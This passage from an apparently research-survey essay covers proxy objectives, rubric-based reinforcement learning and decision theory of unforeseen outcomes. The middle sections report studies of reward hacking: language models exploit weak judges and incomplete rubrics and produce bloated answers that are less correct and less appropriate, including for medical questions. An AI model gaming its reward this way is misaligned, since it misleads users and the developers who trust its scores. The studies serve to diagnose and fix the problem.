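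Neth's own, less demanding suggestion is that the human stop the agent when things start getting worse and then look for a better proxy. The human needs to know only whether utility is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult, because the recommender does little damage just after the peak, effects can be delayed, and something other than the agent may have caused them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also find that stopping short of full optimisation can help. They prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy containing very little information about the designer's preferences improves on the starting point if the agent optimises it gently enough. A very capable agent needs a much more informative objective. In their simplest case, suppose that one outcome in a hundred is safe and the agent can bring about one outcome in a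 million. To reach a safe outcome at least half the time, the agent's objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the designer's preferences.

That is only about 290 kilobytes. The requirement grows as safe outcomes or attainable ones become rarer, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent's objective might need millions of terabytes. But these are rough guesses, and the main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Attributes are useful because values are usually related, so an answer about travel time helps to score every journey. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value but leave other kinds of generalisation for later work.

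An experiment on language models supports updating the proxy, within limits. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then trained a small language model to score highly on it. A much larger reward model stood in for the people. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected new preferences about the latest language model's answers and trained a new reward model.

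In the first round, strong optimisation pushed the larger model's ratings below zero. By the fourth round, the ratings stayed positive under similarly strong optimisation if the language model restarted from its original state each round. Keeping all the earlier preferences gave the best results. Improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's language model, it did not recover from earlier overoptimisation.

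The reward models in this experiment received the whole answer, so their errors came more from imperfect learning than from a missing attribute. Language models trained against checklists are more like the recommender, and researchers have measured the harm from leaving criteria off the checklist.

### A fifth attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a fixed number of attributes, L. Whoever sets up the problem knows all L attributes and has a utility for every state. Only the agent's objective is incomplete. The model therefore covers an unlisted attribute, such as the travel assistant's honesty, but not outcomes that need new terms, such as replacing the journey with a video call.

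Suppose the recommender starts generating a private feed of synthetic posts for each user. Revenue still has a clear level. Diversity could now mean variety within one feed or differences between feeds, and it's unclear what community well-being means if the users never meet one another. The first theorem can't predict that well-being will fall to its minimum, because someone must first decide its level in this new state. Telling the system about all four attributes wouldn't settle this, and neither would telling it to hold the unlisted ones fixed.

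The second remedy has the same gap, because the human may change the list at every check but can only choose from the original L attributes. The model has no step where the designers see the private feeds and realise they also care about, say, whether users can tell that a person wrote what they are reading.

One NeurIPS referee rejected the model's premise because it seemed to require an AI agent that could perform arbitrary tasks, and no such system existed. That objection is weaker now that AI agents think up and run their own businesses. But the more freely an agent can act, the less plausible it is that anyone knows all L attributes in advance.

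## Language models trained against checklists

Developers train many language models by trial and error. The model produces several answers to a question, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the final answer or run the code. No program can check medical advice this way, so developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one question. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

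Researchers call training against a checklist "rubric-based reinforcement learning". It tests Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes in practice, because training pushes the model hard towards whatever the rubric contains.

### A rubric as an additive utility function

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

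reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight,

where all weights count as positive. This is the additive utility function of decision analysis. Each criterion is an attribute with two levels, so vᵢ is 1 if the answer does well on the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and kᵢ is the criterion's share of the total weight. By Fishburn's condition, adding up the marks is correct only if it makes no difference which good and bad marks occur together.

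A person or, more often, a language model writes down the weights without using standard gambles, and some are hard to defend. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a patient who asks what could be causing neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, and stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient already knows, has a weight of 8.

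Writing a new checklist for each question is better than using one checklist for all of them. But the model can answer with any text, so whoever writes the checklist doesn't know the possible answers in advance.

### Errors by the judge

A poor answer can get a high reward because the judge credits it with criteria it doesn't meet, or because it meets the criteria but the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed their experiment to separate these causes.

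They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts. For each domain, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which was not used in training, checked the results. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with it on 92% of the criteria in both domains.

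Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the judge, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, so the model was increasingly learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They credited a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted an answer that mentioned the right topic without making the required statement.

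A judge may even give credit for something the answer doesn't contain. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) had a language model delete everything that a particular criterion required from 1,000 answers. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 70%.

A better judge reduces these errors and also improves results on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians. The medical model trained with the strong judge improved from 0.21 to about 0.32, while the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.29 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

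### Gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the base model it started from. The panel read both models' answers to 500 prompts. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it did not.

Without the rubric, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

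| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

To explain this, the researchers sorted the 12,956 criteria in these rubrics by what they reward. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for things to avoid. For safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer, the share rose from 25.6%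 to 60.4%.

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the faults an answer should avoid are harder to list than the facts it should contain. An answer can be misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false in too many ways to name. Some rubrics have a broad criterion against false statements, which can cover many errors. But criteria that require the judge to verify correctness made up only 3.6% of the weight, and they are the hardest to apply because the judge has to check every claim.

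Some of the presence criteria are strange. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues also used, for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers. The answer must have a section titled "Upper Age Limit", include a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and use each of two technical names for the injury twice. The rubric also rewards brevity, but a model can score higher by ignoring that criterion and meeting the others.

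The evidence for harmful gaps also has weaknesses. Even without the rubric, the panel had a kind of list, because it was instructed to rate five qualities, pay special attention to factual correctness, and score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they favour the base model's style. The effect was also much milder with HealthBench's own rubrics, in which presence criteria hold 76.1% of the weight. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 with those rubrics, and the panel without a rubric preferred the base model on 57% of the prompts with a clear winner. The link between presence criteria and worse answers is a correlation, and each configuration was trained only once.

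### A vital criterion that easy ones can outvote

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal but attributes it largely to the sum. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each particular question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training used neither set directly, but the training rubrics resembled the coverage criteria.

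Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for the case. One of those criteria was that the reply should not bury the referral in a long text.

An invented rubric shows how a sum can produce this. It has one vital criterion, sending the patient to hospital, with a weight of 5, and eight easy ones, such as a reminder to drink water, with a weight of 1 each, for a total of 13. An answer that sends the patient to hospital and meets two easy criteria scores 7/13. An answer that meets all eight easy criteria but never mentions the hospital scores 8/13.

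Now suppose the vital criterion and the two easy ones form a group, and the answer earns their combined weight of 7 only if it meets all three. The other six criteria still count separately.

| | Weighted sum | With the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital and two easy criteria | 5 + 2 = 7 | 7 |
| All eight easy criteria, no hospital | 8 | 0 + 6 = 6 |

The criteria and their weights are the same, but the order has reversed. In generalized additive utility, the group is a single term over three attributes, with a value of 7 when all three are at their better level and 0 otherwise.

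Grouping also changes how much the model's score rises when it improves on a criterion. Suppose it meets the vital criterion one time in twenty and each easy criterion nine times in ten, independently of one another. If it starts to meet one of the grouped easy criteria every time, its average score rises by 0.1 points out of 13 under the sum. With the group, it rises by 7 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.03, because the group usually fails anyway. Raising the chance of meeting the vital criterion by the same ten percentage points adds 0.5 points under the sum and 7 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.57, with the group. Grouping therefore raises the gain from improving on the vital criterion from five times the gain on a grouped easy criterion to eighteen times.

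Grouping can also go wrong. An answer that sends the patient to hospital and meets only one of the two grouped criteria scores 6/13 when the criteria are summed but zero when they are grouped. The zero would be absurd if the missing item were the reminder to drink water. An all-or-nothing group makes sense only if each part is worth little without the others.

The researchers also checked the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Under the weighted sum, mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase could change it.

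Their remedy is ProRubric, in which a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups before training. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition that makes the group score zero whatever else the answer contains. The 32 criteria for the car accident become four groups: recognising an emergency, possible causes, the examinations to expect, and clear communication. For example, the first group scores zero if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. With ProRubric, appropriateness was 36.8 and coverage 35.0, both better than with the sum.

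### A missing criterion or a wrong sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes enough variations to compare the two explanations. All of these results are for medical prompts and average three training runs, apart from the untrained model:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
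| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum with one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric with the same added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

The added criterion required an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

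Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the same criteria with ProRubric recovered 8.9 points (32%), which is good evidence that the sum caused part of the drop. Keeping the sum but adding one missing criterion recovered 8.2 points (29%), so the gap in the rubric also contributed. Making both changes recovered 17.1 points (61%). Both explanations therefore seem correct but incomplete, since 11 points remain unrecovered.

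These shares are rough. The added criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria measure, so it had an unusually good chance of helping. But the training judge applied it badly. A stronger model checked a sample of the judge's negative verdicts on the untrained model's answers and found 52% unjustified. Some of the changes to the sum may have filled gaps in the checklist. A judge that gives one overall score can mark an answer down for a flaw that isn't on the checklist, and failure clauses add content to the rubric. Removing most of those clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points. Grouping the criteria without rewording them is the cleanest test of changing the sum.

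Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed how appropriate they were. Answers from grouped criteria were nearly as long as those from the sum, but considerably more appropriate.

The two faults need different fixes when a bad answer gets a high score. If the answer fails a criterion that should have been decisive, the designer can combine the existing marks differently. If it meets every criterion, combining the marks differently won't help, so the designer has to add a criterion or let the judge look beyond the list.

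A change in the formula can still reduce an unlisted harm indirectly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, answers that met more presence criteria contained more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. A formula that gives less credit for extra material should therefore lead to fewer false claims, even if no criterion mentions them.

### Vetoes and random omissions

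Failure clauses work as intended within a group. When the researchers edited an answer to recommend an unnecessary high-risk test, its reward rose by 0.3 under the weighted sum and fell by 5.8 under ProRubric. But the clauses only cover failures that their writer thought of. ProRubric also still adds the groups' scores together. In the car accident example, recognising an emergency has a weight of 59 out of 233, so an answer that fails this group and passes the other three scores 174/233, or 75%.

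Putting all the criteria into one group would stop this trade between groups. When the researchers tried this, appropriateness was about the same as with ProRubric, but coverage fell to 33.5. About two thirds of the time, all the sampled answers to a prompt received the same reward, so the training algorithm had nothing to learn from. A reward may have to allow some compensation between criteria to reflect small improvements.

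Yang, Guo and colleagues keep the sum but leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, a technique they call rubric dropout. They score all the answers to a prompt against the same shortened list, so the scores remain comparable. This is meant to stop a model from relying on a shortcut for meeting one criterion, since that criterion is often absent.

Suppose each criterion in the invented rubric has a 50% chance of being absent at any step. The answer without the hospital still scores higher on average, by half a point instead of one. But it now scores higher at only 50% of steps, while the answer with the hospital scores higher at 45% and the two tie at the rest. Because the algorithm rescales the rewards within each set of answers, a small lead can count as much as a large one, so the pressure towards the worse answer becomes much weaker.

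In Yang and colleagues' experiments, dropout mainly slowed the decline in quality. Without it, a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria improved the stronger judge's late scores by up to 3 percentage points in medicine and 7 in science, but hardly changed the peaks. Leaving out 60% was slightly worse than leaving out none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good. Almost all of these results come from single runs. Dropout also never adds criteria, so training never penalizes an error that the full rubric misses.

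### Rubrics that change

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding missing criteria in a rubric before training begins. One language model writes a bad answer that earns full marks, another confirms the flaw, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, the rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that adds that Paris is in Asia gets full marks, so the revised rubric also checks the additional fact.

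After up to seven rounds of this, scoring answers with the rubrics identified the better of two 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics the same model wrote in one attempt. When the model described possible flaws without writing a flawed answer, the average was only 71.7%. Models trained on the improved rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

This repairs only the gaps that one model can find and another can identify as flaws. The other fault remains because the score is still a sum of equally weighted criteria. If the revised rubric had five criteria, the answer that puts Paris in Asia could still score 4/5.

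Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric revises the rubric during training instead. At regular intervals, a program gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model being trained often fails, and a language model rewrites vague criteria. For example, "Considers the patient's location" might become a requirement to ask where the patient lives. To avoid giving credit for missing content, the judge also scores whether the required information is present and whether the evidence supports it, and the lowest score counts.

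This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the proxy objective as the agent changes the world. The method's benefit seems to come largely from updating the rubric. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model on the final version of the rubric, it achieved only 5% of the full method's gain on difficult medical conversations and 21% on questions about dental X-rays. They ran each configuration only once, so these percentages are uncertain.

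MetaRubric keeps the original requirements because the rubric might otherwise drift towards whatever the model already does. It can therefore clarify existing criteria but can't add new ones. As a general safeguard, it multiplies the reward by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of three scores for relevance, coherence and concision. Extra facts can't make up for a low Q. But the multiplier never falls below one half, so a rambling answer with a Q of 0 that meets every criterion still earns as much as a focused answer with a Q of 1 that meets half of them.

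A penalty for moving away from the original model needs no list. It discourages every change in the model's behaviour, including changes nobody has named, so it comes close to holding the unlisted attributes fixed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the strongest such penalty, used with the weighted sum, kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4. ProRubric with a milder penalty reached 30.5 on coverage and 48.0 on appropriateness. The penalty also blocks good changes nobody has named, so it is useful mainly when the original model is already fairly good.

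Stopping training early would be a simpler precaution, but the designers would have to do it soon after training began. In a repeat of the medical experiment, training on the weighted sum cut appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

### Domains where rubric training helped

The collapse occurred only on some kinds of question. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also rated appropriateness in four domains by the same general standards, such as adapting to the user and avoiding repetition. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. Two judges without a rubric also preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers don't know why writing improved. Across seven benchmarks in the four domains, the weighted sum raised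 the small model's average score from 39.2 to 45.6, so training against an incomplete list was still useful overall.

On ResearchQA, a test of answers to scholarly questions, the weighted sum even scored slightly higher than ProRubric (62.9 against 61.1). Breadth matters a lot in a survey of research methods, and a sum of presence criteria measures it fairly well.

The science results also depend heavily on the judge. When two judge models compared science answers without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs it could decide, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra completeness to be worth the length. Readers differ on this too, so neither verdict is obviously wrong. In medicine, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro supplied the main scores, its agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a standard measure, close to the physicians' average of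 0.65 with one another.

All of these experiments used small models. The comparisons that found worse answers despite a strong judge or a better formula used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and undeserved credit grew about as much as before. But that result concerns errors by the judge, and a more capable model might be better at meeting the vital criteria and so rely less on the easy ones. Three of the studies also trained their models on rubrics from RubricHub, so the severity of the collapse may partly reflect how those rubrics were written.

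One comparison suggests that the same rubrics are much safer for choosing among finished answers than for training a model directly. RubricHub's publishers had sampled six answers to each question and kept the one with the highest rubric score. A model that learned by copying these answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model, and its coverage was about as good as ProRubric's. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the copied answers may have come from a stronger model. Copying also lowered the scores on some science and medical examinations. Still, an incomplete rubric can do only limited damage when it picks the best of six ordinary answers, because none of them came from a model trained for hundreds of steps to exploit it.

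## Models of a decision maker who expects the unforeseen

Someone who writes a rubric may be sure that some answers will have faults it doesn't mention, without being able to name any of them. Economists and philosophers have asked how a rational person should act in that position, and what should change after "awareness growth", which is when the person conceives of an outcome or action they had not thought of before.

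Standard probability theory does not account for the unforeseen. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a complete list of possibilities, gives each a probability, and crosses some off as evidence arrives, so the list can shrink but never grow. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), the economists Karni and Vierø worked out how the list could grow. One of their examples is Columbus, who could plan for shipwreck, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a continent that no European knew about.

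### States made from actions and consequences

Decision theorists usually take the possible states of the world as given. Karni and Vierø construct them from the actions a person can take and the consequences the person knows about. A state specifies which consequence each action would have. If an illness can be treated with an old drug or a new one, and each can succeed or fail, there are four states: both drugs would work, only the old one would, only the new one would, or neither would. If someone discovers a third consequence, there are 3 × 3 = 9 states.

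The later model in *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a consequence called "none of the above" before anyone has discovered what it is. It stands for whatever the person has not thought of, which could be one thing, many things or nothing. In the paper's example, doctors have prescribed one drug for years, while a new drug did better in trials but may have long-term side effects that nobody can yet describe. Each cell of this table is one of the nine states, with an invented probability.

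| | New drug succeeds | New drug fails | New drug: none of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old drug succeeds | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Old drug fails | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Old drug: none of the above | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patient can fully describe four of the states, which have a total probability of 0.90. The bottom row is zero because the patient trusts the old drug's long record. So the model can represent a person who thinks some actions are more likely than others to bring a surprise, which seems right for an agent choosing between a routine booking and a plan of its own.

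Ten actions and ten consequences already give ten billion states, so a program could not list them all for a realistic agent. The construction is more useful for stating exactly what should change after a discovery.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Suppose a traveller thinks a flight will arrive on time with probability 0.5, up to an hour late with probability 0.3, and later than that with probability 0.2. The traveller then realises that the airline might divert the flight to another city, and gives this a probability of 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for the three original possibilities. Under the rule that Karni and Vierø call reverse Bayesianism, the ratios between the original probabilities stay the same, so the traveller multiplies each by 0.8 and gets 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. If the traveller later rules out a diversion, ordinary Bayesian updating divides these three probabilities by 0.8 and restores their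 original values.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from the assumption that a discovery should not change which of two bets a person prefers if the bets differ only in what they pay in the old states. This determines the ratios but not the probability of the new event, so the traveller could have given the diversion a probability of 0.02 or 0.9 and still obeyed the rule.

The model with "none of the above" has a similar rule, but it also allows the person's sense of ignorance to change. Suppose the patient learns that the new drug can cause a rash, and gives this a probability of 0.05. If the patient still thinks there is a 0.10 chance of some further surprise, the total probability of the four old states must fall from 0.90 to 0.85. But the patient might lower the 0.10, thinking that the main surprise is over, or raise it, thinking that a drug with one hidden effect probably has others.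 Karni and Vierø compare the exploration of the Earth, where each discovery left less to find, with the discovery of atoms and DNA, which showed people how much they did not know.

An elicitor can measure this sense of ignorance with a question similar to a standard gamble. The patient chooses between a known chance of a prize and a bet that gives the same prize if nothing unforeseen happens. If the patient finds the two equally good when the known chance is 0.9, the patient assigns a probability of 0.1 to something unforeseen happening. The elicitor can ask again after each discovery.

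Some discoveries also rule out old states. In a generalisation of *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) describe an injured athlete who expects to miss next month's competition without a painkiller and to have an even chance of being ready with one. The athlete then learns that the drug is so addictive that anyone who takes it will need rehabilitation and may never compete again. This rules out being ready next month. The revised rule preserves probability ratios only among old states that remain possible, and only one of the athlete's two does, so there is no ratio to preserve.

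### A utility for "none of the above"

To choose between the drugs, the patient also needs a utility for the unknown side effect. A standard gamble can't measure it, because nobody can offer a patient a certain outcome that nobody can yet describe. Karni and Vierø require that every bet can be settled once the uncertainty is resolved, so their bets deliver the unknown consequence only in states where a discovery has occurred.

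Suppose success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. The elicitor describes two contracts that differ only if something unforeseen happens. Then one contract gives the patient an ordinary failure, and the other gives success with probability p and otherwise whatever consequence has been discovered. If the patient finds the contracts equally good at p = 2/3, then 0 = 2/3 + u/3, where u is the utility of the unknown consequence, so u = −2.

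The old drug has an expected utility of 0.6. The new one has 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.5, so this patient takes the old drug despite the new one's better record. A patient whose u was above −1 would take the new drug. Karni and Vierø prove that if a person's preferences satisfy seven axioms, one such number represents the person's attitude to the unknown, with low values reflecting fear and high values excitement.

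The patient's choices can reveal this attitude even if nobody mentions the unknown. Given the choice, the patient bets on the new drug's success, because its chance of success is 0.7 and the old drug's is 0.6. If success and failure were the only consequences the patient had in mind, taking a drug and betting on it would be the same gamble. A patient who bets on the new drug but takes the old one must therefore expect some other consequence.

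Karni and Vierø suggest that the same analysis applies when people know about a consequence but fail to consider it in a particular decision. This makes their decision maker similar to an assistant with a fixed list of outcomes. "None of the above" then stands for every unlisted outcome, and the assistant uses its utility to decide how boldly to act.

However, a single number for all unlisted outcomes is too coarse. The traveller in the earlier examples gave an honest ticket a utility of 0.50 and, when asked, gave 0.37 to a ticket bought with a false bereavement claim. Suppose the traveller would like to replace the journey with a video call, and considers the best trip as good as a 0.8 chance of the call and a 0.2 chance of the worst trip. Then 1 = 0.8u, so the call has a utility of 1.25. Until someone asks about them, the lie and the call both count as "none of the above", so the assistant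 will prefer both to the honest ticket if its number for the unknown is above 0.50 and reject both if it is below. A low number is still useful as a precaution, especially if the assistant can ask before it gives up on an idea.

### Whether old preferences survive a discovery

Karni and Vierø's model assumes that a discovery doesn't change how a person ranks lotteries over familiar consequences, a property they call invariant risk preferences. This assumption lets an elicitor keep the old answers and ask only about the new outcome. For instance, when the traveller gives the video call a utility of 1.25, the best and worst trips stay at 1 and 0.

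Experimental evidence is mixed on whether people's attitudes to risk stay the same after surprises. Karni and Vierø cite one experiment, by Ma and Schipper, that could not reject this assumption, and another in which attitudes to risk shifted. Ma and Schipper suspect that participants in the second experiment were still expecting surprises, in which case their attitude to the unknown may have changed instead.

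The case is harder when someone discovers a new attribute. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe a person who is thinking of going to the cinema but doesn't know which film is on. The person cares whether the film is French or German and whether it is a thriller or a comedy, then realises that the difficulty of the language also matters. Suppose the person had given a French thriller a utility of 0.7 and a German comedy 0.6. With language taken into account, a French thriller is worth 0.8 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is hard, and a German comedy is worth 0.7 if it is easy and 0.4 if it is hard. If the language is hard in half of French thrillers but only a tenth of German comedies, the average utilities are 0.55 and 0.67. The person now prefers the German comedy, although both kinds of film were on the list from the start.

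Karni and Vierø could reply that "a French thriller" was never a consequence in their sense. Steele and Stefánsson note that the framework they use treats consequences as maximally specific, so each one describes everything the person cares about. The hard French thriller and the easy one would then be different consequences, and the person's preference between two fully described films need not have changed.

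This defends the theory but is little help to an elicitor, who asks about outcomes described by a few attributes. A discovery can split any of these outcomes into better and worse versions. The elicitor also can't drop the assumption and keep the rest of the original model, because Dominiak and Tserenjigmid proved that the other axioms imply it, as Karni and colleagues acknowledge.

### Cases where the ratios should change

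Steele and Stefánsson object mainly to the rule for probabilities. They allow that it may hold in the restricted settings its defenders use, but deny that rationality requires it in general, because learning of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

In one of their examples, your partner claims to be working late, but you see her going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. If you had thought an affair twice as likely as a warm friendship, you might now reasonably think it half as likely as a warm friendship. Similarly, when physicists first heard of special relativity, they became more confident that measurements of the speed of light would always give the same result, a hypothesis they could already state.

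Refining a list can have the same effect. In the cinema example, the person thinks the owner is simple-minded, so once the person considers language difficulty, a film with easy language seems likely. The person associates easy language with thrillers, so becomes more confident that the film is a thriller and not a comedy.

Steele and Stefánsson consider several replies. One is that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so no old ratio has really changed. They answer that this saves the rule by making it place few constraints on ordinary beliefs. Another reply is that the cinemagoer had reasoned badly before, having known the owner's character all along. But the cinemagoer could not have made the inference without the idea of language difficulty.

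A more promising reply splits the change into two steps. The person first adds the new possibility without changing the ratios, and then learns something that changes them. This works well for the traveller if a forecast of fog brought the diversion to mind, because the forecast is also evidence that the flight will be late. Steele and Stefánsson object that often nothing happens that could count as the second step. Separating the steps might still be a convenient way to organize a program's updates, as long as the program doesn't treat the ratios from the first step as final.

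*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) gives a pair of cases that are harder to repair. In one, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat, and you hear singing in the shower. You give Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each of being the singer. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. A natural response is to give the landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4 and the other tenant 0.2.

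Suppose you are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. You should keep heads at 0.5 and divide the other half, perhaps giving the lion 0.4 and Stonehenge 0.1. If you preserved the ratio of heads to lion, you would have to give tails a probability above 0.5, even though the coin is fair.

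The two cases have the same formal structure, so no rule that uses only the old probabilities can get both right. Karni and Vierø's rule would handle the coin correctly if the listed consequences were heads and tails, but not if they were heads and a lion, so someone has to know before the discovery which description to use.

Mahtani thinks the difference comes from attitudes people already have to possibilities they are not conscious of. You would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant if Bob lives in what looks like communal accommodation, but astonished if you had often stayed in the flat and knew both men well. A model that contains only the possibilities you were thinking about can't explain this. Similarly, a language model running a travel assistant may already contain a lot of information about lies and video calls, even though the assistant's utility function includes neither.

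Philosophers still disagree about what to conclude. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues from Mahtani's cases that we need a theory of how the list of possibilities changes before we can state a rule for extending beliefs to the new list. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate discoveries by treating them as refinements of possibilities the person already had, including catch-alls like "none of the above". Pettigrew observes that epistemologists have no satisfactory account of awareness growth to match their account of learning from evidence.

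### Branches that end in an estimate

In *Bayesian Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened Decision Trees*, Hammond (2024) objects to the large state space itself. A list that covers every state, including the indescribable ones, reminds him of the Aleph in Borges's story, a point in a cellar from which one can see every other point in the universe. Real decision makers use a small model and revise it when something happens that it left out.

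Hammond represents a decision as a tree whose branches are choices and chance events. An event "enlivens" the tree when it adds a branch the original lacked. Since nobody can draw the new branch in advance, Hammond cuts it off where it begins and attaches a number, the decision maker's estimate of how good things would be from there on. He adds these numbers to the set of consequences, so a path can end either in an outcome, which has a utility, or directly in an estimate.

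If η is the probability that a plan leaves the original tree, v₀ its value if it doesn't, and v₁ the estimate for the new branch, the plan's value is

v = (1 − η) v₀ + η v₁.

Suppose a routine booking is worth 0.60. A more inventive plan is worth 0.70 if it goes as expected, but has a 0.2 chance of leading to an outcome the assistant has not modelled. If the assistant estimates the value of that outcome as v₁, the plan is worth 0.56 + 0.2v₁, so the assistant should choose it only if v₁ is above 0.20. Hammond proves that, under consistency and continuity conditions, a rational agent will maximise expected value in decision trees that contain such estimates.

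This is more flexible than a single utility for the unknown, because each branch can have its own estimate. An assistant could give a low estimate to plans that depend on deceiving someone and a higher one to plans that only involve an unfamiliar airline. Hammond accepts that the theorem does not show which estimates are right. His richer notion of rationality would require the agent to justify them.

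Chess programs show how an agent can get good estimates. No program can follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops early and assigns the position a number. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program gets this number by playing many games from the position and averaging the results. The method works because every game of chess ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and everyone agrees that a win is better than a draw and a draw is better than a loss. A travel assistant can also simulate what might follow from an unusual plan, but the simulation may end in an outcome the traveller has never evaluated.

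### Searching for unknown actions

Computer scientists have studied learning agents in a similar position. A common model is the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. The current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state, and each move brings a reward. The usual learning algorithms assume that the agent knows every action available to it.

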